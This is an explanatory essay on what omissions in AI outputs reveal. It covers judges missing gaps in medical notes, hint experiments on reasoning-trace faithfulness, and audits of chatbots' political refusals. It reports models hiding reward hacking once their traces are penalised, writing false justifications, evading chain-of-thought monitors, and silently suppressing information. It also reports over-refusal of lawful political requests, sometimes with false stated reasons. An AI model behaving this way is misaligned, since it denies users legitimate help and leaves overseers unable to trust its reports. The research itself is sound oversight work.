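Fu and colleagues think deleted lines are harder for language models to detect than added ones partly because of how the models process text. A model's attention mechanism weights each piece of text in its input, including any added line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to weight. Performance improved by 36% on average when the researchers marked each deletion, but omissions in an assistant's reply have no such markers.

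The models in that experiment are now old, but a more recent study found a similar weakness in a practical setting. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to consultations and draft the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models, acting as judges, could find the errors in such notes by reading the transcript. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one contained an added or altered statement.

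Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time (chance is 50%) when it was an omission.

In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The best of the eight versions that kept false alarms below 10% flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better on single notes, so the result depends partly on the model, but it too was worse at detecting omissions than additions.

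People may not have the same bias. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, but missed omissions about as often as false statements.

A model may also notice that something is missing and draw the wrong conclusion. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Absence Is Evidence* with questions like whether the train stops at Hatfield. They gave three smaller models a list that didn't contain the item in question. The right answer was "no" if the list was complete and "unknown" if it wasn't. For example, a conference's official index of papers is complete, but the top 20 results of a keyword search are not.

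With plain instructions, the models often wrongly answered "no" when the list was incomplete. Qwen3.5-9B did so 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. When the source only implied that the list was incomplete, as a keyword search does, the models gave the right answer at most a quarter of the time.

Better instructions helped, but they often replaced one kind of error with another. When Min and colleagues asked Qwen to check its own answers, its wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 9%, but Qwen also answered "unknown" for 42% of the complete lists, up from 13%.

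An assistant that has only part of a document can turn an omission into a false statement. If a woman buying a flat asks whether the survey mentions damp, and the assistant has only the first page, it may tell her that the survey doesn't, even if a later page does.

### Checking against a list

An omission is easier to find if the reader has a list of what should be there. In the most effective methods that Fox and colleagues tested, a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?"

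The experiments used two versions of this procedure, one with separate steps for listing and checking and the other with the whole procedure in a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9.1 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6.0 |

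A warning from either method deserves attention, but a lack of warnings is much less informative. Suppose 30% of notes omit something important. If the method with separate steps flags a note, the probability of such an omission rises to about 80%, but if it flags nothing, the probability falls only to 25%.

Neither method worked well when a trace of the missing fact remained elsewhere. For example, a note might omit an examination result but refer to it in the diagnosis. A check for whether the note mentions the result may then find that reference and pass the note.

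Before she asks about the flat, the buyer could make a similar list covering damp, wiring, the roof and any recent surveys, then check the reply against each entry. The twelve visitors who didn't mention damp would then look less reassuring, because she would still have nothing to write next to "surveys".

### The objection that every answer leaves something out

Someone also has to decide what belongs on such a list. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise medical note can properly leave out some of what the patient and doctor discussed. Similarly, buyers don't expect a seller to describe every scratch on a door. If omission alone made an answer deceptive, the term would be useless because it would apply to every answer.

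The best way to judge an omission is by the belief it produces. Shi and colleagues count an output as deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. A seller who replaces a survey that found damp with a remark about fresh paint may well convince the buyer that the walls are dry, whereas leaving out the colour of the bathroom tiles doesn't make her believe anything false about them.

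A summary can recommend an insurance plan and still describe it fairly, so this test also separates persuading people from misleading them. The two people who compared summaries for Giannouris and colleagues separately judged which version would make someone more likely to do what the institution wanted. For the pairs with the smallest changes, they picked the version with a goal in 50% of their judgements, but they thought it gave too good an impression in only 14%.

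The reply has two weaknesses. First, the same words can produce different beliefs in different readers. A builder who hears that someone has just repainted a bedroom might suspect damp. A study therefore has to specify whose beliefs it is about. The low agreement about paltering suggests that even careful readers will sometimes differ.

Second, the definition covers an assistant that never received the survey. Its reply about the paint would mislead the buyer just as much, but wouldn't be evidence that the assistant or the agency was hiding anything. To conclude that either was, the buyer would need evidence that the assistant had the survey and that its contents affected the reply. Like the tenant with the heating bills, the buyer could look for that evidence by asking the same question about other flats.

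## What a reasoning trace leaves out

Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If the buyer could read the trace behind the reply about the fresh paint, she might learn whether the damp survey had affected the reply. A trace containing "the survey found damp, so mention the repainting instead" would be strong evidence of concealment. If the trace discusses the paint and the twelve visitors but never mentions the survey, she may conclude that the survey played no part. This is another argument from silence, and it depends on coverage, which here means how reliably the trace would have mentioned the survey if it had mattered.

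### The hint experiment

To measure this, researchers plant an influence themselves and then look for it in the trace. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask the same question again, adding a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
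3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

A few switches may be coincidences, but the hint probably caused most of them, since nothing else in the question changed. The Anthropic team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's traces therefore omitted the hint 75% of the time when it had changed the answer. Even if they always omitted the hint when it had no influence, an omission would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of no influence. Someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of influence at 43%.

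In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and several kinds of hint, and in 10,276 cases a text hint changed the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace depended on the hint. The last column of the table assumes that when a hint had no effect, the trace never appears to depend on it.

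| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged depending on it | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 1.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 2.2 |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 3.3 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 4.5 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 4.9 |

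When a reasoning trace doesn't mention a hint, we can therefore be more confident that the model didn't use it if the hint was a stolen answer key than if it was a professor's opinion. Young suggests that models are trained to flag ethical violations, but may not admit deferring to an expert because it conflicts with their training to reason independently. He also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, models are least likely to mention influences that people wouldn't object to.

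The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, put the rate of acknowledging the professor at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor but base its argument on something else. By the looser count, complete silence about the professor is at most 37 times as likely when the professor didn't sway the model as when the professor did. The ratio is probably lower than that, because a model that mentions nearly every professor who sways it probably mentions many who don't. If it mentioned 90% of those, the ratio would be 3.7.

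The rates also don't generalize well from one study to another. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's. His hints were more explicit, his judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

### In the trace but not in the answer

Most users read only the answer, so Young also searched the traces and the answers separately for words such as "professor" and "grader".

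| Model | Traces with such words | Answers with such words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned that there was a hint. Averaged over all 12 models, words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers.

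Young describes the gap as suppression, which may be too strong. Keyword matching can't distinguish a trace that relies on the professor from one that merely repeats the question, so the trace figures for acknowledgement are probably too high. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a sentence or two has little room to explain how the model reached its answer. The agents that had to answer in a fixed format left out their failures, possibly for the same reason. The gap matters to readers whatever its cause, because an answer that doesn't mention an influence is much weaker evidence that the influence was absent than a trace that doesn't mention it.

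### Incomplete or false

A trace that omits the hint could still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment does not distinguish unfaithful traces, which misrepresent how the model reached its answer, from incomplete ones, which leave part of the process out. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any account of them in ordinary sentences has to be selective.

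One study first reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint led them to switch answers, at least 80% of their traces didn't mention it. The study then ran other tests on the same traces, including one that replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces considered unfaithful for omitting the hint passed this test, and for one combination of model and hint, 60% did.

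Their main evidence for incompleteness comes from sampling. They had each model answer every question 128 times with the hint and kept the n attempts that ended in the hinted answer. If c of those n traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from them mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over the questions. If 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, for example, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%.

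With the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint came as data tags, or as black squares marking the suggested option, drawing more traces hardly raised the score. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the traces that didn't mention the professor were incomplete, because a model that never discloses an influence wouldn't start doing so when more traces were drawn.

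They acknowledge the worry that the measure cherry-picks by crediting a model for its one candid trace out of 16. They answer that if candour occurred at random, the score would grow similarly with k for every kind of hint. This isn't convincing, because the score rises with k whenever any trace mentions the hint, but very slowly if mentions are rare. At one mention per 1,000 traces, faithful@16 would be under 2%, which would look flat on a chart. The curves may differ only because models mention some kinds of hint more often than others.

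The result is still useful to someone who can run the question many times. If 16 of Gemma's traces all reach the same answer and none mentions the professor, the likelihood ratio against the professor's influence is up to about 10, compared with less than 2 for the Llama models. For the data tags and black squares, the ratio stays close to 1 even after 16 traces.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal test supports their argument better. They gave a model the question without the hint, along with a trace it had written under the hint's influence but without mentioning it. This trace made the hinted answer more probable than the model's ordinary trace did. Part of the hint's effect had therefore passed through the written reasoning, sometimes by making the other options less likely. Similarly, a survey that a trace never mentions could still affect which facts about the walls the trace discusses.

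They also admit that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was poor. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their conclusions held when they repeated the other tests on traces containing none of the hint's words. But they can't tell whether a trace that doesn't mention the hint is a shortened account of reasoning that involved it or describes separate reasoning that ran alongside.

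The dispute matters less to the buyer than to researchers. If the trace is incomplete, its account of the paint may accurately describe part of the reasoning, but she still can't conclude that the survey had no influence. An invented trace is more harmful than an incomplete one. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when the Anthropic team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

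### Penalising what the trace mentions

Training can make omissions from a trace less informative. Developers often reward a model for passing automatic checks, and the model may find a shortcut, such as rewriting a check so that it always passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. If training also rewards or penalises what the model writes in its trace, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

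Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training pressure on written reasoning, using an existing run that had applied such pressure. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

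The 61% refers to vocabulary and overstates how many hacks went quiet. The share of hacks that the trace did mention fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a drop of a little over a quarter. Even so, silence lost most of its value as evidence. Assuming that an honest solution never comes with a mention of hacking, the likelihood ratio of a silent trace in favour of honesty is

P(silent | honest) / P(silent | hack) = 1 / 0.112 ≈ 8.9

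at the start and 1/0.364, or 2.7, at the end. Suppose that 20% of solutions were hacks at the start, and that hacks themselves became 26% more common. The probability that a solution with a silent trace is a hack would then rise from 2.7% to about 11%. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would think that the training was working.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025. Penalising a model for thoughts about cheating at first made it cheat less, but it then learned to cheat without writing about it, according to ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent*. Accidentally grading a little of a model's reasoning may do no measurable harm. OpenAI found that it had inadvertently graded the reasoning of several GPT-5 models, including in fewer than 0.6% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y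 descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*. The company found no significant loss in its ability to monitor the models. In a report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors.

Training can also make a model more likely to acknowledge what influenced it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge hints that influenced it, then trained it further in a setting that rewarded following wrong hints. It acknowledged the influence up to 94% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that skipped the first stage. At those rates, silence has a likelihood ratio in favor of no influence of about 17 for the first model and 1.1 for the second. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test hints closely resembled the training hints, so the habit may not extend to other kinds of influence.

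### Steps too complex to leave out

The model can take the professor's answer, or steer away from the survey, without writing anything down, so a trace that doesn't mention such an influence is only weak evidence that there was none. An omission is stronger evidence when the task is too long for the model to do without writing intermediate steps. Suppose the assistant reports what the flat's heating cost over three years and says that it added up 36 monthly bills. If the trace contains no sums, and the model can't add 36 numbers without writing some of the sums down, it probably didn't add them.

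By the same reasoning, traces give some protection against elaborate deception. A plan to keep false figures consistent across dozens of documents would be difficult to carry out without notes, so a trace that shows no sign of either is better evidence against such a plan than against a simple bias. This holds only if the model can't disguise its notes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results from tests of whether models could alter their traces on instruction, for instance by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most models managed this less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and they did worse on harder tasks and in longer traces.

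That reassurance didn't last. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the trace, the model sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning, only commands to software tools. Hiding reasoning may still hurt performance, since thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its trace but performs worse on hard tasks when it does so.

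Models are also getting better at working without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links this to the underlying model getting better at predicting text, and expects traces to become harder to rely on as models become more intelligent. Because newer models need to write down fewer steps, a step's absence from the trace may be poor evidence that the model didn't take it, even if it was good evidence for last year's model.

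A long trace doesn't prove that the model needed to write it, either. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The estimate matched what the trace had revealed so far at only 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept deliberating in the trace. Replacing the text of these steps hardly affected the accuracy of the final answers. The estimate is crude because it tracks only the probability of the correct answer, but it suggests that traces often leave out that the model has already settled on an answer.

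A reasoning trace can mislead a supervisor. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. Nobody has explained the difference, but a plausible account of an action may have made the monitor less suspicious of it. In other studies, reading the trace helped monitors catch problems.

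The letting agency could investigate the missing sums by having its assistant total 100 similar sets of bills without a trace. If it gets 5 totals right, a correct figure with no sums behind it probably came from somewhere else, such as an annual statement in the file. If it gets 90 right, it may well have added up the original bills without writing anything down.

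## Audits of refusals in deployed assistants

Researchers can audit a commercial assistant from outside, without seeing its hidden instructions, filters or training data. They send it groups of requests that differ in one respect, count the refusals in each group, and look for something that could explain any difference.

A single refusal has many possible explanations, but comparing responses to similar requests can rule some out. When researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi to help organise a lawful petition in two Chinese cities, it declined and pointed them to official channels. When they changed the place names to Canadian ones and kept the rest of the request the same, Kimi supplied a plan. So neither a general avoidance of political organising nor a filter on the word "petition" can explain the refusal.

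Even a matched pair can mislead, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. In another audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two of five identical requests for a protest flyer about Japan's prime minister. Auditors therefore repeat each request. They also test several models to distinguish one company's patterns from the industry's. They test in several languages because a model may learn different behavior from the text in each one.

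### Changing only the country

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 72 groups of three requests for help with lawful, peaceful activity. In each group, one request concerned China, one a foreign democracy and one an invented place, and the requests differed only in the city names and the name of the government. The table shows the share that the models openly refused in English.

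| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A model that was prone to refusing in general would have refused about equally often in all three columns, and one that reacted to place names would have refused less often only for some places, whether or not they were in China. So the difference has something to do with China. Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. Their gap was 23 percentage points and the Chinese models' was 62, so the remaining 39 points may be due to something particular to Chinese developers. That figure is rough because the American models refused almost nothing in the other two columns and could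 hardly have refused less.

Half of the requests also asked for help organising other people, such as for a strike or boycott, and half asked for help with research and writing that the user would do alone. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. The Chinese models refused 60% of the requests for help with organising and 33% of those for help with work done alone. Opposing the government made a smaller difference, of 15 points. The models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government.

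Similarly, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors of Chinese social media tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action. A model that only protected the government's image should have complied with requests to organise a rally in support of it. But ordinary caution about crowds probably explains part of the pattern. The American models' refusal rate also rose, from under 1% to 15%, and the Chinese models were 8 points more likely to refuse when the event was non-political, such as a charity book drive.

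The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without mobilising anyone, which is stricter than the censors' own practice. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of them as not mobilising anyone. The researchers could not distinguish between three explanations: developers may refuse too much because they are unsure what regulators will punish, safety training on other subjects may have spilled over, or the training data may have taught the models to avoid such criticism.

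In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank by 42 points. The models also gave more evasive answers in Chinese, so the smaller gap overstates their openness. They sent users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, though it remained smaller than in English.

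### Comparing Chinese and American developers

Chinese models might refuse more political requests simply because they refuse more of everything. To check this, Liu and colleagues also compared 58 harmful political requests, such as requests for help with rigging an election, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. Their measure was

(Chinese − American refusal rate, political) − (Chinese − American refusal rate, other harm)

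In an invented example, Chinese models refuse 70% of the political requests and American models refuse 50%, while for other harmful requests the rates are 80% and 75%. The gap is 20 points for political requests and 5 points for the others. Subtracting those 5 points to account for the Chinese models' general strictness leaves 15 points of the political gap.

The actual estimate was 18.4 points, but the evidence for it is weak. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" and four "American", and about 17 of these produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The result also depends on which American models are included. Without GPT-4o the estimate was 16.8 points, and without both GPT-4o and Gemini it was −0.9. The experiment that changed only the country is more convincing because it compares each model with itself, so its result depends little on which other models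 the researchers chose.

### Criticising leaders in ten places

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and that Meta funds through a trust, ran a broader audit in March 2026. The audit, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers ten models from six companies, including Meta. The Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, making each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

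The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. With only ten places, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the plausible range is from 2.8 to 27.

The same models showed no such gap on other requests, so they weren't avoiding restrictive countries altogether. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. They refused requests to justify or satirise violence 92% of the time for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones.

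The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for criticism about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. If 16% is Claude's ordinary rate for such requests, then 43 of every 59 refusals about restrictive places depended on the place. Gemini 3 Pro went from 1% to 30% and Llama 4 Maverick from 0% to 30%, so by the same reasoning nearly all of their refusals about restrictive places did too. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about permissive places and 24% about restrictive ones, so a user who sees it refuse once can infer almost nothing about how it treats restrictive countries.

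The next table shows how many of five identical requests for a protest flyer about a named leader each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
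| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matched requests can also show that a model's explanation for a refusal is false. Sonnet declined to write a flyer about Erdogan and wrote that it made no such material about specific world leaders, adding, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five requested flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who asked only about Erdogan would have had no reason to doubt the stated rule.

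It is tempting to conclude that the models enforce the laws of the countries concerned. Gemini encouraged this reading by citing laws against insulting the monarch in almost all of its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But the Board chose Turkey because it enforces laws of this kind, and both Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdogan. Sonnet has the opposite problem with Taiwan, where it refused 47.5% of requests for criticism, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's laws can't explain that, though nervousness about anything connected with China might. (The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models contradict its own totals, so they are best left aside.)

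No Thai or Saudi law obviously applied to these requests either, since the Board sent them from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. A company may still be cautious, and several of the companies' terms of use prohibit breaking local laws. A model trained with similar caution might apply the law of the country in the request because it doesn't have the user's location.

Concern for the user's safety is another possible cause, because protesting is more dangerous in the restrictive places. The Board found some support for this in the opinion questions. When a model answered that there were no good reasons to join a protest, its reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of cases for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones. These are the models' own accounts, which the Board considers unreliable. An auditor could test the idea better by stating in half of the requests that the protest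 will take place in Brisbane. If concern for the user's safety causes the refusals, the models should refuse those requests less often.

Training data could also produce such patterns without any decision by a company. Earlier research found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when the user wrote in the simplified characters of the mainland, but not in the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The comparison is useful because the language is much the same in both scripts, and the main difference is who wrote most of the text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a similar finding from a study in *Nature*. ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers attributed such differences to government influence on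 training text, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

The Board wrote its requests only in English, so it can't tell whether its own results come from the same source, and it concluded that it could not determine the causes. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings and got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

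### Ruling out ignorance and filters

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. About 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals. In one test, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer a question about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. YandexGPT, a Russian model, responded to a question about Hunter Biden by suggesting a web search.

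But some of the refusals had innocent causes. When a question about Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, misspelt her name, Mistral replied that it relied on training data up to 2023. Gemini pointed out that two famous men were named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the evaluating model counted this as a refusal too. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not know the person, but suggest that declining to answer when it could have invented something might still reflect extra caution about certain figures. That is possible, but it would be odd to count a model's honesty about not recognising a misspelt name as evidence of censorship.

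Comparing refusal rates across languages helps to separate refusals caused by a lack of information from those caused by policy. A model that refuses because it lacks information should refuse least in the language it handles best. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT instead had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, which a lack of information explains poorly. It better explains the refusals of Mistral, which peaked in Arabic.

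The form of a refusal is some evidence of its source. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies, and every model produced some refusals in varied wording. Stock replies are weaker evidence of a filter than errors are, because training can also teach a model to repeat itself, as GPT-4o did when it gave identical refusals to many different requests.

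A direct test would switch the filter off and change nothing else. Noels and colleagues came close with Gemini, which refused far more often with its default safety filters than with most of them off. But the two sets of replies also came from different versions of Gemini.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, one at a time, and asked them to repeat it. Because the models had the text, lack of knowledge couldn't explain a refusal. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, whether the text was in English or Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

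They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter on its own. The filter flagged topics sensitive in China more often than any other category, mostly for violence, which accounted for 81.5% of everything it flagged. It also flagged a passage about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. Histories of peasant rebellions or political persecution contain a lot of violence, so a crude filter could flag the China topics most often without any rule about China, even though the pattern may look like political censorship.

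The stated reasons for refusing were often doubtful here too. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text. It declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs partly because of its length, but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

### Finding omissions from outside

A model can avoid a subject without refusing, and an audit can detect this only by comparing the answer with a fuller account. Noels and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of other models. If at least 80% of the models mentioned that a politician had committed a certain crime, for example, the researchers counted it as an omission when another model didn't mention it. The models agreed in this way about the crimes of 310 people from one group of developed countries, and GPT-4o left out at least one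 such crime for 9% of them.

This test measures each model's coverage against the other models' answers, so it can't detect a fact that most models leave out, and it may penalise a model that disagrees with a largely Western panel. Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had high omission rates, but their answers were also shorter, which may partly explain those rates. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them, which would fit a policy of omitting information without saying so. However, the models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so one or two answers could change this result.

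Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with its reasoning traces. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 requests failed outright, four with the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight with an empty reply. For another 72 topics (11%), the trace contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them.

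Those 72 answers are good evidence that the omissions arose between the trace and the answer. The model addressed the topic in its reasoning, so it hadn't misread the question. Many of the topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action, which again matches the censors' priorities. The test is crude, though, because an answer that discusses an event in different words would also score zero.

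To find subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues copied each reasoning trace into a related model, DeepSeek-V3, as a new prompt. They treated its reply as the answer that the reasoning should have produced and compared it with the original answer. Words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" often appeared in DeepSeek-V3's reply but not in the original answer, which they took as a sign of suppression.

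But the words missing most often included "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". Such words might appear if DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes treated the trace as a draft and commented on it. In that case, some of the "missing" words were never part of the answer R1 was about to give. The method could also miss omissions, because V3 comes from the same company as R1 and may avoid the same subjects, and because a trace may itself leave things out.

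The comparison group was weak as well. Qiu and colleagues used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming, and found no blocked or off-topic answers among them. Even if the model went off topic equally often on both sets of topics, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no off-topic answers in 20. The answers on sensitive topics also kept significantly fewer of the question's words on average, but the two groups differed in much more than political sensitivity. A better comparison would have paired each censored Chinese event with a similar one elsewhere, such as a factory fire in each country.

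### Changes from one month to the next

A sudden change in refusals can suggest a cause if it coincides with an event. Dai and colleagues repeated their test about every two weeks from July to September 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, in the same week that the Texas legislature passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against distributors of abortion pills. OpenAI had not announced either change.

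These percentages look less dramatic as page counts. The rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Each round requested each page only once, so a borderline page could move in and out of the results by chance.

To check this, Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen, 100 times on each of certain pages. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, even though it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. A page refused 75% of the time would look newly refused in about 19% of comparisons between one round and the next (0.25 × 0.75), even if the model had not changed.

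The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 consistently refused some of these pages in September, but nobody had run the same 100 repeats in August. An auditor who wants to detect changes needs to take repeated samples before they occur.

The link to the news is weaker still. With 52 categories, several models and a new round every two weeks, some category is likely to jump while it is in the headlines. Dai and colleagues present the Texas bill and the war in Gaza only as possible explanations. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no increase, which would be strange if OpenAI had adopted a new policy on Israel in August, although the company might have been testing the policy on one model.

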